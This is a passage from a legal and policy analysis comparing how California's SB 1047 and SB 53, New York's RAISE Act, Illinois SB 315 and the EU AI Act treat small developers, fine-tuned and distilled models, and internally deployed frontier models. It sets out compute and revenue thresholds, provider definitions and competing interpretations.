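The sponsors' main reply was that the bill did not apply to start-ups. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said more carefully that the "vast majority" of AI start-ups would have little or no new duties. That qualification is correct, because a young company that had raised a billion dollars could have spent $100 million on one training run. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argued that the bill's real targets were the biggest companies, and pointed out that Y Combinator and the investment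 firm Andreessen Horowitz, two of the most vocal advocates for start-ups, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Small developers could also suffer without having any duties themselves if large companies stopped releasing the open models that they build on. Fortune (2024) lists the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and the former Google Brain head Andrew Ng among the critics of SB 1047, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. Li argued in an August opinion piece that the bill would hurt universities and small companies because they depend on open models. The AI Alliance feared that no company could release a model openly if it had to be able to shut down every copy. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

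That dealt with the shutdown problem, but developers still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cautious company might well have kept some models closed for that reason. Nobody could show how often this would happen, so I would not call the fear refuted. But saying that companies might keep some models closed is a much weaker claim than saying that the bill regulated start-ups.

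Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it ignored small models that might be dangerous.

### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53 originally used compute as its only size test. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September, the legislature had raised the figure to $500 million and created a lower tier for developers with less revenue.

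AGORA's copy of the enacted text defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition sets no minimum revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on releasing a new frontier model | basic facts, such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | the same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
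| Critical safety incidents | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the same |
| False or misleading statements | banned on catastrophic risk | also banned on compliance with its own safety framework |
| Whistleblowers | no retaliation or gagging | the same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Published safety framework | no duty | must publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
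| Risks from internal use | no regular reports | regular summaries to the state |
| Civil penalties under the Act | none | up to $1 million per violation |

The last row matters most to a small company. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the Act. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and a court can order it to pay their legal fees.

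The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Their letter, reprinted in the committee's September *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. It also quotes the governor's expert working group, which advised against tests based on the developer because they can miss important companies and catch big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53's lower tier has no revenue test, so the groups went too far in saying that the bill covered models only if the developer had $500 million in revenue, though they were close to right about enforcement.

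Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended lighter treatment for smaller companies on the grounds that they are less likely to develop powerful models. That is a good reason for a compute threshold but a poor one for adding a revenue test, because any company in the lower tier has already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The better argument for the revenue test is that a framework and regular assessments cost money. The legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and wrote into the Act that this could require further legislation.

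Revenue also doesn't always reflect what a developer can afford. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells nothing stays in the lower tier, because money from selling shares is not ordinarily revenue. Yet it could easily pay for a safety framework. A company whose sales jump from $200 million to $2 billion in one year also stays in the lower tier until the following January. The affiliate rule brings some developers into the higher tier by adding the revenue of a controlling company to that of its subsidiary, but it doesn't count the revenue of a large investor without control.

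Non-profits may fare worse than companies under SB 53, which does not define "gross revenues". American accounting rules generally treat donations as revenue, so a non-profit laboratory that received $600 million in gifts could count as large, while a company that raised the same sum by selling shares would not.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Its revenue test is not limited to income from AI, so tuition fees, research grants and hospital income would presumably count. A major private university would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a frontier model, and would have heavier duties than the $3 billion laboratory. It is less clear whether the Act covers state universities, because it applies to a "person" and does not define the word. SB 1047 defined it with a list of private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the bill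 did not cover state universities. The question is theoretical for now, since universities lack the computing power to train a frontier model. The University of California supported SB 53, which also provides for a plan for a public computing cluster to help address that shortage.

The Act has no exemption for open-source releases either. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must also publish the transparency report.

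### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

This spending test would have covered the laboratory with $3 billion and no sales. Even without the exemption, it would have left out a university with a large budget but a small computing bill. But outsiders cannot easily check what a developer spent on computing, whereas many companies have audited revenue figures.

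The March 2026 amendments brought New York's law close to California's by setting a $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no sales therefore escapes the heavier duties in both states. The change also makes an academic exemption more valuable, because a big university exceeds the revenue threshold even if it has bought no chips. Under the earlier spending test, a university needed an exemption only once it had spent $100 million on training.

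Illinois followed with SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with two other enacted state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but the revenue threshold matters more there because of an audit rule. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. A frontier developer whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would then have to bear that cost.

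### Small providers in the EU

The EU's rules reach much further down. A provider can be a company, a public body or a single person, and there is no minimum revenue. A start-up that spends $140,000 on training a general-purpose model and puts it on the Union market has these duties under the AI Act:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request.
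- It must tell companies that build on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of having their works used for training.
- It must publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template.
- If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there.

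These duties are mostly paperwork, and a developer that kept good records during training can do much of it quickly. The upper tier is far more demanding and also has no exemption for small companies. A start-up can reach 10^25 operations for about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of becoming a frontier developer in California. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks unless it rebuts the presumption.

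Small firms get help with compliance, but those that provide general-purpose models don't get a lower maximum fine. Under Recital 109 in the Act's preamble, duties should be proportionate to the type of provider, and small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply. For most breaches of the Act, a small company's fine cannot exceed a percentage of its turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 as adopted in 2024 sets the limit at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is *higher*. A start-up with €1 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, but this is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

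Open-source providers get more relief. They need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. According to the Commission's guidelines, models licensed only for research or non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do models that users must pay for. The exemption ends if the model enters the systemic-risk tier.

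The Act's exemption for "personal non-professional activity" covers people who *use* AI systems and does not mention people who develop models, so a hobbyist who trains a model has to rely on other provisions. A developer places a model on the market only by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away. Under Recital 109, people who develop models for non-professional or scientific purposes need not comply. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves, but this one and the commercial-activity requirement together probably protect an amateur who posts a model online for free. They would not protect an amateur who charges for access, and a freelance consultant who gives a model away to attract clients is a harder case.

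Universities have a firmer basis for exemption, because the Act itself excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Because of the word "solely", a university that trains a model for research and later licenses it to a company can no longer rely on the exclusion. If the model is general-purpose, the university will probably have the same duties as any other provider.

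## Is a fine-tuned or distilled model covered?

Most small organisations fine-tune an existing language model on their own data rather than train one from scratch. In the EU, fine-tuning almost never makes them providers of a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 is less clear about a company that fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations. Distilled models raise a different problem, because a small student model can learn much of what a very large teacher model can do while using little training compute of its own.

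### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act's preamble says that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not say when this happens. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

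Suppose a start-up fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which its developer trained with 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The start-up uses 10^21 operations, which is enough to process about 21 billion tokens and costs roughly $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour.

10^21 ÷ (7.2 × 10^23) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%

The threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the start-up would become a provider only if it used 240 times as much training compute, which would cost about $330,000.

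The test mostly depends on the amount of training data. If training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and the modifier retrains the same network, the number of parameters cancels out. The modifier then crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would have made it riskier to modify large models than small ones.

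A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations if it is any other general-purpose model

The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it would cut the threshold to about a seventh, which the start-up could reach for $46,000. A customer can therefore become a provider because its supplier withheld the information the ordinary test needs.

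Only someone other than the original provider can trigger the test, because the Commission treats the provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle. It can be hard to say who the modifier is when a customer sends data to the provider's fine-tuning service but never receives the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor, which suggests that the customer will often not count as the modifier.

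A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter duties than the original developer. It must document its changes. Its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all systemic-risk duties.

The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". That may change as companies put more compute into the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that these stages took 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. An outside company doing that work on somebody else's base model would have used two thirds as much compute as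 the original training, which is twice the threshold.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not say whether a company applying the test must add up the compute from successive modifications. A company that used 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn may or may not have crossed the threshold. It is also unclear which model counts as the original when a second company modifies the first company's version.

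Another gap concerns models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company has added only 22%, so it does not become a provider under the criterion, and the first company's own total is still below the threshold. According to Hacker and Holweg, the April 2025 draft would have made the second company a provider once the combined compute crossed 10^25. The final guidelines dropped that rule, although the Commission could still find the modification significant on other grounds.

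### Small modifications that create large risks

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, think a compute test alone should not decide which modifications are significant. They were writing about the draft guidelines, but the final text kept the one-third figure. Their main objection is that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. With far less than a third of the original compute, it can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or make the model misbehave in areas that the new data never touched.

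They considered treating every modification as substantial unless tests showed otherwise. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but they concede that many small companies could not do the testing. They instead propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check for harm that the modification might cause. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would normally pass the scan. Fine-tuning on news reports about crimes might not, because the model could then generate false claims that real people had committed crimes.

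The objection to relying on compute is sound, but the proposed remedy is harder to apply and may impose duties that don't address the risk. A start-up can calculate its compute in an afternoon, but two careful people could disagree about whether a scan has revealed a "major" risk. A provider in the lower tier has to document its data and respect copyright, and neither duty would stop a chatbot from defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg notice a similar mismatch in their example of a maintenance assistant that looks up outdated manuals, and they conclude that ordinary liability law deals with it better than the rules for general-purpose models do.

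They would also apply the scan to system prompts and document databases, which are not part of the model under Sun and colleagues' definitions. An app builder whose prompt asked for hate speech could then become a model provider without changing any parameters. It would be simpler to hold the builder responsible for the app.

The final guidelines partly address the criticism. Under them, compute is only an indicator of whether a model has changed significantly, so the Commission could still pursue a company that used little compute to strip the safeguards from a systemic-risk model. Whether it would do so is harder to predict because the FAQ presents the one-third figure as if it were the whole test.

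A modifier below the threshold can still be liable for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the same test of "substantial" under the directive and the AI Act, but the Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability. To divide liability, Hacker and Holweg suggest running the original and modified models side by side. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier should be liable. If the original developer also contributed to the harm, both may be liable.

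### Does light tuning make a frontier developer in California?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) adds the compute of any later fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" to that of the original training run. It has no equivalent of the one-third test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model.

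The answer is less clear when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose a retailer downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^21 to answer customers' questions. The result is presumably a frontier model, since the original run counts. But the retailer has duties only if it is a frontier developer, meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power for that model to meet the technical specifications of a frontier model.

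On a narrow reading, the person must have used more than 10^26 operations itself. The retailer used 10^21, so it is not a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the technical specifications include the rule that the original run counts, so the retailer is treated as having used the model's whole total.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Lawfare), leans towards the broad reading. Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's open Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model that was above the threshold, it might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the tier that must publish a safety framework.

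The narrow reading is better. Curl relies on the definition of a frontier *model* and does not discuss the words "the person has used" in the definition of a frontier *developer*. Those words would add almost nothing if a predecessor's compute counted as the tuner's own, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition. The narrow reading also fits the Act's findings, which mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But no court has decided the point, and a cautious company with Airbnb's revenue would want an answer before risking penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up has less to fear, since even on the broad reading it would be in the penalty-free lower tier.

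Curl warns that, under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor (a coding tool), Harvey (a legal assistant) and Character.AI (a companion chatbot) could tune open models and offer abilities close to the frontier with little oversight. The original developer would have published a transparency report on its own version, but nobody would have to publish one on the tuned version. In some cases there would be no frontier developer. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, the resulting model could be a frontier model even though neither company had used 10^26.

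By contrast, a company that is already a frontier developer must publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the Act does not say that the existing model must be its own. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so they largely set the test themselves.

Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl thinks the California Department of Technology could make this change, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on all three frontier definitions until June 2026, and the department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The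 department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both would be difficult under a test based on how much of a company's business is AI development.

### How SB 1047 treated derivatives

Under the final text of SB 1047, which was vetoed, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative" without making the tuner a developer. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the cost condition would have mattered only if the price fell below about 48 cents per chip-hour.

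The figure is 30% of 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but it was fixed, so it was a smaller share of a larger original model's training compute. The table shows who would be responsible for fine-tuning someone else's model if that model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Compute added by the tuner | EU one-third test | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, narrow reading | SB 53, broad reading |
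|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | tuner not a provider | derivative, original developer answers | tuner not a frontier developer | tuner is a frontier developer |
| 4 × 10^25 | tuner not a provider | tuner is the developer | tuner not a frontier developer | tuner is a frontier developer |
| 8 × 10^25 | tuner is a provider | tuner is the developer | tuner not a frontier developer | tuner is a frontier developer |
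| 1.1 × 10^26 | tuner is a provider | tuner is the developer | tuner is a frontier developer | tuner is a frontier developer |

SB 1047 also made the original developer responsible for models fine-tuned below the bill's threshold. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This closed the gap that SB 53 leaves, but it put a heavy burden on companies that published their weights, since they had to anticipate what strangers might do with them.

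The EU guidelines contain a weaker version of the same idea. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

### Distilled models

Suppose a company uses a model with 405 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of text, and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on that text from scratch:

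- training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 operations
- generating the text takes about 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23
- training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22

Compute used to generate the text counts toward the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk if the text is not publicly accessible, but compute used to train the teacher does not. The student's total is therefore about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of that threshold. Only the 4.8 × 10^22 operations used to train the student count toward the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so the student is not presumed to be one, although its teacher is presumed to pose systemic risk.

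Leaving out the teacher makes some sense, because one teacher may have thousands of students and most will not inherit all its abilities, though some will inherit a lot. Hacker and Holweg argue that when a teacher is above a threshold, its student should be presumed to have the same generality and capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. The guidelines contain no such presumption, so the Commission would have to show that a particular student was exceptionally general or designate it as a systemic-risk model.

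Coverage also depends on who distils the model. If a provider distils its own model, the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle suggests that the smaller version counts as the same model, so a systemic-risk provider can't avoid its duties by releasing only the smaller version. If another company distils it, Hacker and Holweg consider the student a new model and that company its provider. That is clearly right for a student trained from scratch. If the company instead trains an existing small model on the teacher's answers, the one-third test should apply, with the small model as the original, and the company may have no provider duties.

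*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that synthetic data and frequent updates are weakening the link between a model's initial training and its abilities. Another study in the same series proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour.

SB 53 does not mention distillation. It refers to modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student model trained from scratch is a separate network, not a modified version of its teacher. Curl argues that California may need to count the teacher's compute anyway. Otherwise a developer could train a very large teacher, distil it, and release a student with frontier abilities that falls outside the law. The company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but it would not have to publish a transparency report when it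 released the student.

Counting the teacher's compute would be difficult. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, as Curl notes, so neither a company that distils Qwen nor a regulator could calculate the total. A student model may have several teachers, and its developer may have collected their outputs from the public web without knowing which model wrote them. The state would also have to decide how much training on a teacher's outputs is enough for the teacher's compute to count. If any amount were enough, a hobbyist who tuned a small model on a thousand answers from a frontier chatbot would legally be the developer of a frontier model.

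New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with some of these problems. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a second definition of a frontier model, which covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The student also had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's. This definition didn't require adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but it still required establishing that the teacher was a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause covered students with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the main definition.

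The distillation clause would not have covered hobbyists or most start-ups, because its cost condition excluded inexpensive student models and the Act's $100 million spending test excluded small developers. It would have applied mainly to the compact models that large laboratories distil from their biggest ones and sell at lower prices. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause. Curl wrote in December 2025 that New York's attorney general would face the same questions about distillation as California's officials, and this has been true since the amendments.

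## Does EU law cover a model that its developer only uses internally?

EU law probably covers a very capable general-purpose model once its developer starts using it for real work in the Union, even if nobody outside the company has access. The argument for this depends on a non-binding recital in the AI Act's preamble, not on any of the Act's articles. The Act mostly excludes models that are still in testing, and ordinary in-house models that neither support a company's products nor affect anyone's rights.

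### Placing on the market and putting into service

The AI Act is product legislation, so whether it applies depends on how a product reaches its users. Under Article 2(1)(a), it applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market or put AI systems into service in the Union. The article does not mention putting a *model* into service.

This omission matters because only "putting into service" plainly includes a company's own use. Placing on the market means making something available on the Union market for the first time, which under Article 3(10) means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free. Putting into service, under Article 3(11), means supplying an AI system for first use, to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A company that builds an AI tool and gives it to its own staff in Paris has therefore put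 a system into service.

Under the articles alone, a company's own use of its model would trigger the rules for systems but not the rules for models. A frontier laboratory would then have very little to comply with, because the systemic-risk duties all belong to the rules for models. The rules for systems mostly concern high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring but not writing code.

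### How Recital 97 connects the two

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* deals with a company that builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system. If the company then puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". For a laboratory with an unreleased model, the argument has four steps:

1. The laboratory adds an interface and tools to the model, which makes a coding assistant. The assistant is an AI system.
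2. It gives the assistant to its engineers in the Union, which puts the system into service for the laboratory's own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the assistant now counts as placed on the market.
4. Article 2(1)(a) therefore applies to the laboratory as the provider of a general-purpose model.

The recital's next sentence makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

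The European Commission's FAQ states the same rule in reverse, so that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, answers "Generally, no" when asked whether the Act applies to a model that is only used internally, then gives the same two conditions. The Commission and the firm agree on the rule, but a company that read only the first line of each would get opposite impressions of whether the Act applies.

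How far the Act covers internal use depends on the meaning of "essential", which the Act does not define. If a process is essential only when the company could not provide its product without it, almost no use of AI would qualify, since people could usually do the same work more slowly. If a process is essential whenever the product currently depends on it, many uses would qualify. A model that checks every customer's payment for fraud is probably essential under the wider test and possibly under the narrow one, while a model that drafts the minutes of staff meetings is not essential under either.

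Under the sentence right after the exception, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential negative effects. The natural reading is that a company can't use the internal-process exception for such a model. But "relevant" obligations might mean only those that some other event has already triggered. Under an earlier sentence of the recital, the duties for models begin once a model is placed on the market, so "always" might mean "always after that point". The Commission's FAQ also applies the two conditions without distinguishing systemic-risk models from others. The natural reading is still better, because if the drafters had only wanted to repeat that duties follow placement, they would have had no reason to write "always" or to put the sentence right after an exception.

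### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, gives the fullest argument that the Act covers most internal use. It follows *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in December 2025.

Pistillo's main argument combines the four steps above with the factual claim that laboratories rarely get much use out of a bare model. To write and run code, a model needs an interface, access to files, computing power and permission to act. Once a developer adds these, the result is a system, so almost any serious internal use would meet the condition in Recital 97. Only a model not built into a working system would stay outside the Act until release.

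Pistillo also suggests a broad reading of "placing on the market" that does not depend on the recital. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On that basis, giving a model to one's own staff could count as making it available on the market. He concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

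The Commission's guidelines include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market, but only if those processes are essential to a product or service, or affect people's rights. Pistillo cites this example in support of the broad reading but omits the condition. He also mentions Recital 97's exception only in a footnote, and leaves it out of his conclusion that any general-purpose model triggers the Act once it is part of a system in service. That conclusion is too broad for models without systemic risk, but it holds up better for systemic-risk models, which under Recital 97 should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

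The argument is also limited by location, because Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union". Pistillo accepts that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret this. His clearest example is a foreign laboratory that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal system. Two other provisions reach further, but only for systems. Article 2(1)(b) applies to anyone in the Union who uses an AI system in their work, and Article 2(1)(c) applies to companies abroad whose system's output is used in the Union. A laboratory that ran a research agent in California and sent the results to colleagues in the Union could come under Article 2(1)(c). The duties for models would not clearly apply as well, so a laboratory might avoid them by limiting access to the model to staff outside the Union.

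### The case against

The contrary reading, which Pistillo sets out fairly, starts from Article 2(1)(a). The legislature used "putting into service" for systems but not for models in the same sentence, and one would normally assume the omission was deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. An opponent would say that a recital can't bring internal models into scope if the articles leave them out.

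The case law gives this objection some force. Pistillo relies on a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice said that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. He applies a similar principle elsewhere in his chapter, when he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109 on scientific research because it would depart from the text of Article 2(6). An opponent can argue that Recital 97 likewise should not extend "placing on the market" to a product that never reaches a market.

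Recital 97 is best read as explaining the articles rather than contradicting them. The Act does not define "supply" or "commercial activity", so a court has to find their meaning elsewhere, and a recital written for this situation is an obvious source. I think a court would more likely than not accept this reading, but it is contestable, and a company with a lot at stake would dispute it.

Pistillo also replies that the contrary reading leads to an anomaly. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the internal systems built on them, it would apply to an in-house tool that contains a narrow model but not to one that contains a far more capable general-purpose model, even though the second tool is more worrying.

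This is a good argument against an extreme position that opponents don't need to take. As Pistillo notes in a footnote, they can say that the rules for systems apply to internal use even though the rules for models do not. The Act would then treat both in-house tools alike, and the anomaly would disappear. A laboratory's most capable model would still have no systemic-risk duties before release, however heavily the laboratory relied on it. Given the Act's purpose, that gap is a reason for a court to prefer Pistillo's reading, but it doesn't show that the contrary reading is incoherent.

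### The research exclusions

Even if internal use can trigger the Act, Article 2(6) exempts research, but only for systems and models "specifically" made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could argue that its internal use is research, but a general model that it also means to sell does not qualify, even if only scientists have used it so far.

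Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is not exempt once the resulting system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows the definitions in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research supports product development and can run at full production scale.

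By analogy, the exemption in Article 2(6) would cover small models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. It would also cover an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 and forced most of the weights to zero, which made the models' computations easier to trace. Work on using the company's chips more efficiently, however, would be product-oriented.

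The comparison with chemicals helps classify research by its purpose but is less useful for classifying it by scale, since, as Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific. EU data protection law also takes a broader view of scientific research, and its preamble includes technological development and privately funded research. The difficult case is a model that a laboratory trains only to do AI research and never sells. On Pistillo's approach, the model is product-oriented because it exists to improve the laboratory's future products. On the data-protection approach, its only purpose could be scientific research, so Article 2(6) might exclude the kind of model that worries people most.

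Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model from the Act until its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) is a separate exemption for models made for research. If putting a system into service includes internal use, the Article 2(8) exemption ends when that use begins. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

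The last clause of Article 3(63) is more awkward because it is part of the definition. A model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market is not a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the clause would exclude an unreleased model that writes research code, because the laboratory is using it for development.

Recital 97 describes the same exclusion with the words "for the sole purpose", which slightly supports a narrower reading. The exclusion also applies only before placement, so it would end once the coding assistant went into service and the model counted as placed on the market. This argument is somewhat circular, because the recital's rule on placement is about general-purpose models, and under the literal reading of the clause this model isn't one. But the literal reading has a worse problem. Every model in training is being developed,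 so no model could be general-purpose before its release, and the duty to notify the Commission during training would never apply.

### Four cases

Suppose a bank trains a small network to send incoming letters to the right department. The network is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, and its training compute will be far below 10^23 operations. The bank has put an AI system into service for its own use, which brings hardly any duties unless the use is high-risk. If the bank had trained a general-purpose model for the job, the internal-process exception would probably apply. The bank would lose that exception if it used the model to decide which complaints to answer, because that could affect customers' rights.

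A contractor that trains a general-purpose model for a single insurer in Madrid is placing it on the market, even if the contract keeps the model secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples of placement, which include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. Location matters more, and Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts.

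AI laboratories commonly use unreleased models to write their research code. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and the evaluator METR found that laboratories' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If engineers in the EU use such a model through a coding tool, Recital 97 of the AI Act treats it as placed on the market.

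The laboratory would then claim the internal-process exception. It could argue that writing its research code is not essential to any product, because no customer uses that code. The Commission could reply that the laboratory uses the code to train its next model, and can't sell that model without training it. The Commission may not need to win that argument if the internal model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, because systemic-risk models are "always" subject to their obligations. The Act therefore probably covers the internal model, and the laboratory would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks before any release.

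Article 2(8) excludes the same model while it is still being tested. The laboratory may even test how well it writes research code, because testing is not yet use. But it is hard to tell when testing ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of deploying several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" late in training, with more and more staff using them. A snapshot that engineers relied on for their daily work was arguably in service while the next one was still in development. A company shouldn't be able to keep such use outside the Act by calling it evaluation, but a regulator would need the company's own records to prove that it was more than that.

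### What the EU can learn about an unreleased model

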